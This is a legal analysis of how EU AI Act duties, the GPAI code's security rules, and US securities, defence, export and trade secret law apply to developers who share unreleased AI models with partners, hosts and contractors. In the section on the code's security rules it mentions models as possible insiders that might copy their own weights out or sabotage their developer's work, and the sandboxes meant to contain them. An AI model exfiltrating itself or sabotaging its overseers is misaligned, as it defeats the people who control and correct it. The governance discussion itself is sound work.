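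Under the Commission's interpretation, a developer that supplies only an unreleased model's outputs to a customer in the Union would probably also have placed the model on the market, because the model's work is the service. California wouldn't require a public report in that case.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation, so a developer that relies on the literal reading is taking a risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, gives companies a similar warning.

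The dispute matters less for a model a developer plans to sell in Europe. Developers that sign the code of practice agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including its development, so they have to consider the risks of sharing early copies. The dispute matters most for models that never go on sale. Andrš notes that, by OpenAI's account, an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

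### Giving a model to one company

If Maya, the hypothetical chip engineer, works in Munich and a developer gives her team an unreleased model to design her company's next products, the developer has very probably placed the model on the market. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and includes free supply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure among the Commission's examples, along with more obvious cases such as downloads and public interfaces.

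Giving a partner access as a favour can still be a "commercial activity", though the developer might dispute this. Pistillo points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context". A developer that gives away access because it wants better chips is plainly acting in such a context. Nothing in the definition requires a "market" to involve an offer to more than one company, though the developer could argue that the everyday meaning of the word implies this.

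The answer is less clear if Maya's team only tunes the model to run on new hardware. Tuning looks like development, which Article 2(8) exempts until the model is on the market, so the answer depends on whether giving Maya the model placed it on the market. The Blue Guide doesn't count handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. By analogy, the tuning is exempt, unlike the product design. This is close to the purpose test in California and New York, though the European exemption ends once the model is on the market, whatever Maya is doing with it.

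Calling the arrangement a research contract would do little to exempt it from the Act. Article 2(6) exempts a model only if the developer made it and put it into service solely for scientific research. A developer that made a model to sell can't meet that condition by lending it to a laboratory, though the laboratory's work might still be exempt as testing before release.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work such as scaling up production is product-oriented. By the same distinction, building a small AI model to study how deception arises would be scientific. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented research include making better use of graphics processors, which is almost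 exactly what Maya does.

The comparison works better for purpose than for scale. AI research isn't measured in tonnes, and Pistillo acknowledges that some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Judging by purpose is also difficult, because a discovery made out of curiosity may be used in next year's model.

### Recipients outside the Union

If Maya's team worked in Texas, giving it the model wouldn't by itself place the model on the Union market. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission added a reference to the Union or European market to every example in its final guidelines. But if the Texas team shared its access with colleagues in Munich, the developer would find it harder to argue that it had supplied the model only in America.

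The model could also enter the Union market later, if the chip company built it into a system and sold that system there (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). The developer would then be the provider and owe the duties, unless it had explicitly excluded use in the Union, in which case the chip company would become the provider. A developer should still be careful about relying on such a clause. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that the Commission has discussed the limits of relying on terms of use alone, though in the context of high-risk systems.

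A chip that the model helped to design doesn't contain the model, so selling the chip in Europe doesn't place the model on the market. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to systems abroad, but not models, when people use the systems' output in the Union. A circuit description might count as output, but the rules for systems would probably impose few duties for a circuit design tool.

A recipient can also become a provider by changing the model substantially. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations, far more than a chip company needs for tuning.

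### The code's security rules

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Independent experts led its drafting. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

Under Measure 6.1, a developer must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. ALLAI (2025) notes that the appropriate protections depend on this goal. In 2025 Anthropic's voluntary policy left out every insider with access to systems that process its weights. A developer that wrote the same exception into its security goal would struggle to explain which insider threats the goal still covered. But the code doesn't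 specify how skilled or well-funded an insider the developer must stop, so a goal could include insiders and still be weak.

Appendix 4 lists the protections, which include encryption, confidential computing where appropriate, and a register of every device and location that stores the weights. The developer must also have data centres inspected for unauthorised people and devices, and restrict entry to the staff who need it. These protections apply to "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights that the public cannot download. Claude's weights are therefore unreleased, even though anyone can use the model.

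The rules on insiders have four parts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The first is background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the weights or the systems that manage them, or who "might reasonably obtain" such access. The second is training staff to recognise and report insider threats. The third is running models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. The fourth is checking training data for tampering.

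The code includes sandboxes because it treats models as possible insiders. A model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its developer's work, and background checks can't prevent either. Anthropic's current policy also counts AI systems as insiders, but the code is more specific about how to guard against them.

The background check rule combines the employment test and the access test by covering only people who are employees or contractors and can access the weights. It is much narrower than CISA's definition of an insider, and it leaves out Maya, who can only send prompts. That seems reasonable for preventing theft of the weights. It is less reasonable for a model like Mythos, which a malicious user could use to attack other people's software without access to its weights.

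The code exempts a model from its security rules if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. METR drew on the code's Safety and Security chapter for *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which developers can adapt. The August version keeps the exemption and includes limits on unmonitored access to the weights by the developer's own staff.

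### Three kinds of recipient

The table applies the Act and the code to an unreleased model with systemic risk. The developer has signed the code, and all the recipients are in the Union.

| Recipient | Does this access place the model on the market? | Security rules in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Chip company that tunes the model through an interface | Probably not | Secure interfaces to the weights; no background checks |
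| Chip company that designs its own products with the model | Very probably | The same |
| Cloud host that runs the model for the developer | Probably not | Encryption, a register of copies, restricted entry; background checks if its staff count as contractors and could reach the weights |
| Contractor's worker who labels data | Probably not | Background check only if the worker could reach the weights or the systems that manage them |

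The host is the hardest case. Article 55 requires the developer to protect the model's physical infrastructure, even when Amazon or Google owns it, so the developer has to secure the host's cooperation by contract. Whether the host's technicians need background checks depends on how "contractors" is read. A cloud company works under a contract, but "contractor" more naturally means a person who works for the developer without being on its payroll. Even if the term covers the technicians, a developer could argue that strong encryption keeps them from reasonably obtaining access.

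In April 2026 a contractor's employee helped a group of friends use Mythos Preview. The code's rule on background checks would probably not have applied, because as far as anyone has reported, the employee could send prompts but couldn't reach the weights. Better login controls would have been more useful than a background check.

The code also requires developers to give some third parties privileged access. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory must have independent outsiders evaluate its model, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators need access before release, and giving them that access shouldn't count as placing the model on the market, because of the exemption for testing.

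### Enforcement and signatories

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

The Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91), get access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order changes or have a model withdrawn (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release and that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday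 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission can itself receive access to a model under Article 92, and Article 78 then binds it to confidentiality. The Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, instead got access to Mythos 5 after Brussels negotiated with Anthropic, and had begun testing it by September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

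The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By October the AI Office was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during cybersecurity tests (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the first test of the new powers.

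These inquiries may show how far the Commission thinks the Act extends to internal models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require developers to report future ones. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

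The code is stricter about stolen weights than the laws in California and New York, which don't treat a theft as a reportable incident until it leads to harm. A signatory of the code should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. If the weights are stolen from a cloud host, though, the developer still depends on the host to tell it about the theft.

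The AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, which 高 describes as a way to report violations inside those companies. An evaluator or a contractor's worker can therefore report some problems directly to the regulator, without first having to show that the developer employs them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the code's first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported. AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia weren't on the first list. Signing would have changed little for them as recipients, because the code's commitments concern a company's own models. Amazon's signature likewise covers the models it develops but doesn't commit it to anything as a host of Claude.

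### Compared with a policy that only says "insider"

A developer that follows the code has to vet contractors as well as employees. Whether a person needs a check depends on their access to the weights, not on their seniority or the sensitivity of their other work. The developer also has to guard against its own models. If Anthropic's 2025 policy had been this specific, Habryka and Karnofsky could have avoided much of their argument about who counted as an insider, though they might still have disagreed about whether an Amazon technician was a contractor.

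A company's own policy can settle other questions that the European texts leave open. Anthropic's 2025 policy publicly listed which attackers it covered, so outsiders could check the promise against the list. Under the code, each developer sets its own security goal, and the public may see only a summary of it. A company's policy can also cover all its models, wherever they are used. The Act applies only if there is some connection to the Union, which for a model usually means being placed on the market there. A developer's own policy may therefore protect its most capable model when the Act does not, for example if the developer keeps the model in San Francisco and uses it only for research.

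## Rules for outside recipients in securities, defence and export law

Companies and governments in the United States shared secrets with outsiders long before frontier AI models existed. Four bodies of law govern what those outsiders may do, and each gives a different reason for holding them responsible.

| Body of law | Why an outsider is answerable | What the outsider must do | Who enforces it |
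|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | A duty of trust or confidence | Not trade on important non-public information, or pass it to others to trade on | Securities and Exchange Commission; Justice Department for crimes |
| Defence | A security clearance, tied to a classified contract | Vet staff, limit access, report problems, run an insider threat programme | The government agency that oversees the contractor's security |
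| Export control | Nationality | Have a licence in place before receiving controlled technology or passing it on | Commerce Department; Justice Department for crimes |
| Trade secrets | A contract, or circumstances that imply a duty of secrecy | Keep the secret and use it only as agreed | The owner, in court; Justice Department for crimes |

Maya, the hypothetical chip engineer who uses a developer's unreleased model, could be subject to securities, defence or export rules, although the defence rules would apply only if her work involved classified information.

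### Trading on what a model reveals

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Someone at a partner company who has used an unreleased Anthropic model may know that it is much better or worse than investors expect. Is that person allowed to trade the shares?

US law doesn't forbid trading merely because one person knows more than another. The main authority on outsiders is the Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the stock analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated and talked openly about what he found, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of their holdings in the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) censured him. The Court cleared him because he owed the company's shareholders no duty and his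 sources had talked to expose a fraud, not for personal gain.

In footnote 14 of the decision, the Court explained when an outsider owes shareholders a duty. A company's underwriter, accountant, lawyer or consultant can acquire the same duty as its officers if they enter a special confidential relationship in the conduct of the company's business and receive information "solely for corporate purposes". The company must also expect them to keep the information confidential, and the relationship must at least imply a duty to do so. Lawyers now call such people "temporary insiders".

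While Maya tunes the model to run on new hardware, she is arguably a temporary insider of the developer, because she is doing its work much as a consultant would. That argument is much weaker once she starts using the model to design her own employer's products, because her access no longer serves only the developer. The Court cited a case in which an investment bank received confidential information from a company that the bank's client might buy. The takeover fell through, and the bank traded in the company's shares. An appeals court found no basis for liability because the two sides had been negotiating at arm's length.

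The Supreme Court closed most of this gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Met, was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He did no work on the deal, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. Although he owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, the Court held that he could be guilty of fraud because he had secretly used information that belonged to his firm and its client. Under this "misappropriation theory", liability rests on the trader's duty to the source of the information.

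Maya very probably can't trade in the developer's shares, whichever job she is doing. She owes a duty of confidence to her employer, and to the developer if she has signed its agreement. The information must be material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. News that an unreleased model has doubled the developer's best score on a hard test might qualify, but a minor detail such as how nicely it formats tables would not. A colleague who borrows her login without signing anything is in much the same position because he also owes their employer a duty, just as O'Hagan owed one to his firm though he hadn't worked on the deal. If Maya tips off a friend who then trades, the friend is also liable if she breached her duty for a personal benefit and the friend knew or should have known it. Giving information to a friend who trades on it counts as a personal benefit.

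The developer should still put a ban on trading in its contract. Under an SEC rule, a person who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty of trust or confidence. But in 2009 the federal judge in the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban decided that a promise of secrecy wasn't enough without a promise not to use the information. An appeals court set that decision aside the next year without settling the question.

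The misappropriation theory also has a loophole, because liability requires deceiving the source of the information. Someone who told both her employer and the developer that she was going to trade would not be liable under it. She might well lose her job, and if she was a temporary insider, she would still owe a duty to the shareholders.

#### Shares in other companies

A partner's employee may learn more about another company's prospects than about the developer's. Shares in several security companies fell when news of Claude Mythos Preview got out in March 2026. Someone with earlier access could have profited by betting against those shares, even though Anthropic itself had no listed shares then.

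*O'Hagan* suggests that trading a security company's shares on advance knowledge of a new model would also be illegal, because O'Hagan traded Pillsbury's shares on information that didn't come from Pillsbury. But Pillsbury was the target of the bid, whereas a new model affects a security company only through competition, and the prosecution would have to show that the information was material to that company. The SEC won a jury verdict on a similar argument in 2024. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at a drug company, learned that a larger company was about to buy his employer and bought options in a comparable firm. His employer's policy forbade using its confidential information to trade in other companies' securities. One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but a developer could remove much of the doubt by copying that policy.

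The same rules apply when an AI developer is the outside recipient. OpenAI's engineers helped improve AMD's unreleased chips and knew the results before AMD's investors did. They were doing AMD's design work on confidential terms, so they look more like temporary insiders of AMD than Maya does of the developer.

#### What the developer may disclose

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") binds the listed company, not the recipient. *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives its current text. The rule applies when a company discloses material nonpublic information to brokers, investment advisers, investment funds, or shareholders who could foreseeably trade on it. The company must make the information public at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, and promptly if it was accidental.

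Most recipients of models fall into none of these categories, but a few do. JPMorganChase, one of the first companies with access to Mythos Preview, has a brokerage business, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can still share information with them if they have expressly agreed to keep it confidential. That agreement has to cover what their staff learn about the model as well as the software flaws they find with it. When Anthropic relaxed its partners' confidentiality terms in May, it was a private company, so the regulation didn't apply. A listed developer that did the same would need to check whether the exception still applied.

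#### What securities law leaves out

Securities law applies only to trading, and the Court wrote in *O'Hagan* that its prohibition doesn't cover other uses of misappropriated information. Maya's employer could plan its next chip around what she has learned, or a contractor could use the model to attack a bank, without breaking securities law.

*Dirks* does suggest how regulators could determine a developer's "primary purpose" in sharing a model, as the state AI laws require. The SEC objected that an insider could always invent a business reason for passing on a secret. The Court replied that judges can look at objective facts, such as whether the insider gains money or a reputation that will bring in money later. A regulator in California could similarly look at what each company got from the arrangement. The claim that the developer shared the model for evaluation is plausible if it received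 a report on the model's weaknesses, but not if it received a fee and the recipient got a new product.

### The duties of cleared contractors

In the rules for companies that handle classified information, "insider" means people who work for an outside company. Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, in eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, defines an insider as "cleared contractor personnel with authorized access" to government or contractor resources. An insider must therefore have been vetted as well as given access.

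The company needs a clearance before any of its staff can have one. The government must then find the employee eligible, and the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Someone who already holds the information must also decide that the employee needs it for work essential to a classified contract, a condition called "need to know". Under that condition, Maya would get the server settings that affect the model's speed but not the recipe for its training data, even if she had the highest clearance.

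The regulation defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information. By that standard, a data centre technician who could read a model's weights has access, even if he never looks and no one authorised him to. Effective encryption would remove that ability. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's footnote on insiders was about authorisation, which Anthropic or its hosts could grant on paper. There is less room for dispute about whether someone is able to read the weights, because an engineer can test it.

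The contractor must run its own security programme. eCFR's *Procedures* requires it to appoint a senior manager who remains accountable for security, an officer who supervises it and an official who runs an insider threat programme. All three must be US citizens except in unusual cases. The contractor must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so and corrected what it found. Government agencies also review the contractor, sometimes without notice, and a contractor that refuses to take part can't keep its clearance.

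One provision addresses the hardest case for Anthropic's policy, an executive at a host company who orders a theft. Executives who can influence classified work must either get a clearance or be formally excluded. To exclude an executive, the company's board passes a resolution that the executive won't have access to the classified information and can't adversely affect how the company performs the contract. A developer could ask a cloud company for a similar resolution covering its chief executive and the head of its rival AI laboratory. The resolution wouldn't physically stop anyone, but technicians would know to refuse an excluded executive's order to copy the weights, and the company couldn't later claim that the executive had been authorised.

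The reporting duties in eCFR's *Reporting requirements* are much broader than those in the state AI laws, and they apply even if nobody has been injured. A contractor must report adverse information about current and former cleared employees, suspicious approaches to staff, and any refusal to sign the nondisclosure agreement. If it suspects that someone has lost or leaked classified information, it must start an inquiry immediately and report promptly once the inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise. The final report includes the names of the people responsible and any disciplinary action taken.

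Contractors and subcontractors must also report weaknesses in each other's security. When a subcontractor reports certain problems to the government, including signs that it has lost classified information, it must also tell the company that hired it. California's and New York's AI laws impose no such duty on cloud hosts.

These rules apply to classified information, and commercial AI models generally aren't classified. A developer could write most of the rules into a contract, but it would lack some of the government's powers. It can pay for a background check but can't search intelligence files, and it may not be able to make unannounced visits to a chip supplier that it badly needs. A defence contractor complies partly because it would otherwise lose its classified work. A developer could threaten to withdraw its model, but that would put little pressure on a recipient that doesn't much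 need it.

### Exports that never leave the country

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, a company in Texas might need a licence before showing some technologies to a German employee on a temporary visa, even if her American colleagues could see them without one.

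A green card would usually remove the problem, because these regulations don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. The defence rules on classified information are stricter and define a foreign national as anyone who isn't a US citizen or national. So an order that applies to "foreign nationals" may or may not cover a green card holder, depending on which definition its author intended.

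#### Whether the rules cover models

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models almost anywhere. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later used, and officials would have started from a presumption of refusal.

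The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the framework, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it and states that the framework "has never been enforced". The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the category for model weights from the control list when it took effect on 19 November.

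Export law currently has no specific category for model weights or for access to a model through an interface. A developer can generally let a German engineer use an unreleased model without a licence, but it must still obey sanctions and the restrictions on military uses and on particular companies and countries. The model's answers, or files the recipient sends the developer, could also contain controlled technology. For example, AMD would have had to check whether any of the chip designs it shared with OpenAI were on the control list, and who at OpenAI would read them.

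The government can act without a category for outside recipients. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls for its June order on foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's letter threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the order the first known use of export powers of this kind. According to Anthropic's account, which the firm summarises, officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic thought the problem was narrow.

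Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the order, so outsiders can't be sure of its legal basis. The regulations allow the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter in some circumstances, and it may have used that power. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. A developer planning to share a model with a partner's foreign staff therefore needs no licence now, but could receive an order at short notice.

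#### Renting chips instead of buying them

The November rule covers renting chips, which differs from owning them much as sending prompts to a model differs from holding its weights. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in another country's data centre. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre that starts renting to such customers after buying the chips also needs a licence.

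The Commerce Department could write a similar rule for models, requiring a licence for heavy use by certain customers but not for occasional prompts. Such a rule would fit unreleased models better than the abandoned control on weights did, because most recipients never hold the weights. It would also require developers to know who owns the companies they deal with, as the November rule requires of data centres.

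Such controls would have limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The controls could also face constitutional objections. Courts haven't settled whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they are.

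Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The June order excluded even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The best argument for using nationality is that a foreign government may be able to pressure its citizens or their families at home. That is a reason to check some people more closely, but a weak reason to exclude Canadian and Chinese citizens on the same terms.

### Reasonable measures and trade secrets

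A developer that shares a model under an ordinary commercial contract relies mostly on trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Weights and training methods easily meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on how the developer handles them, including how it shares them.

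A trade secret stays protected when its owner shares it with someone who has to keep it confidential. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the right to it. The owner's precautions may also matter, as they did in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a dispute between two makers of printing press parts. Rockwell had given drawings to outside machine shops so that they could make the parts. The shops had promised confidentiality, but Rockwell hadn't always got the drawings back. The appeals court refused to dismiss Rockwell's claim. It reasoned that security has drawbacks, such as making work harder for people who need the information, and that an owner's security doesn't have to be perfect.

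For Maya's access, reasonable measures would probably include a confidentiality agreement that binds her and her employer, her own login, limits on what she can see and an end date. The developer should also keep logs and review them occasionally. If it gave the whole chip company one shared password and never checked who was using it, a court might conclude that the developer had done little to keep the model secret. The standard depends on the secret's value, so measures that suffice for a drawing of a machine part could be inadequate for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

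Maya must not disclose the secrets or use them in ways the developer hasn't agreed to. The statute allows reverse engineering, so unless the contract forbids it, the developer may have no claim if she works out the model's structure by timing its answers. Some technology contracts also have a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember. A developer that accepts such a clause gives away the kind of know-how an experienced engineer is most likely to take with her.

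The developer can sue in federal court for damages or an injunction. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate theft, which carries up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice the developer usually has to act first, and it may prefer not to sue its main chip supplier. The public has no say in that decision, even if the stolen secret could help someone build a weapon.

The statute gives immunity from trade secret liability to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A developer must include notice of this immunity in its agreements with contractors and consultants, as with employees, if it wants the fullest damages against them later. Maya could therefore report a suspected crime to the attorney general without losing a trade secret case over it, although California's AI law probably doesn't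 protect her. The immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, or disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Whether the comparison holds

The obvious objection is that these laws mostly concern secrets, while a frontier model is dangerous largely because of what it can do. Someone could use Mythos to break into a hospital without revealing anything about the model. Securities and trade secret law would give the hospital no remedy, because it isn't an investor in Anthropic or the owner of its secrets.

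Several of these laws cover use as well as disclosure, which weakens the contrast. O'Hagan's crime, for example, was trading on what he knew, which didn't require telling anyone. Trade secret law forbids unauthorised use. The defence regulations define a "defense service" to include helping foreign persons design or repair military equipment, even if the helper hands over no documents. A model gives similar help when it answers an engineer's questions.

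Knowing a secret still differs from having access to a model in what the owner can do after something goes wrong. Nobody can make Maya forget a training method, so the law has to rely on choosing people carefully beforehand and punishing them afterwards. A developer can watch how she uses a model and close her account within minutes. Stolen weights are like a secret because the thief keeps them. The defence rules are therefore a better guide for people who could copy the weights than for people who send prompts, for whom good monitoring may achieve more than a long background investigation.

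Critics can also object that clearances are slow and expensive. Government investigations often take months. If every engineer at the first 50 Mythos partners had needed a clearance, the partners would have lost much of their intended head start over attackers before finding any flaws. Small companies would suffer most, since they can't easily keep staff waiting or pay for a security department. Frontier AI also depends heavily on foreign researchers, for whom clearances are hard or impossible to get.

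But the investigation is only one part of the defence system. Need-to-know limits, named security officials, yearly inspections and a duty to report losses can all start on the day someone signs a contract. A developer could require these of every company given an unreleased model and keep the slow checks for the few people who could reach the weights. It would also help if developers accepted each other's checks. The government already expects its agencies to do this, and asks contractors to report an agency that repeats work another has finished. An engineer at Nvidia or a cloud company may work with several developers' models, and having each developer investigate her separately would add little.
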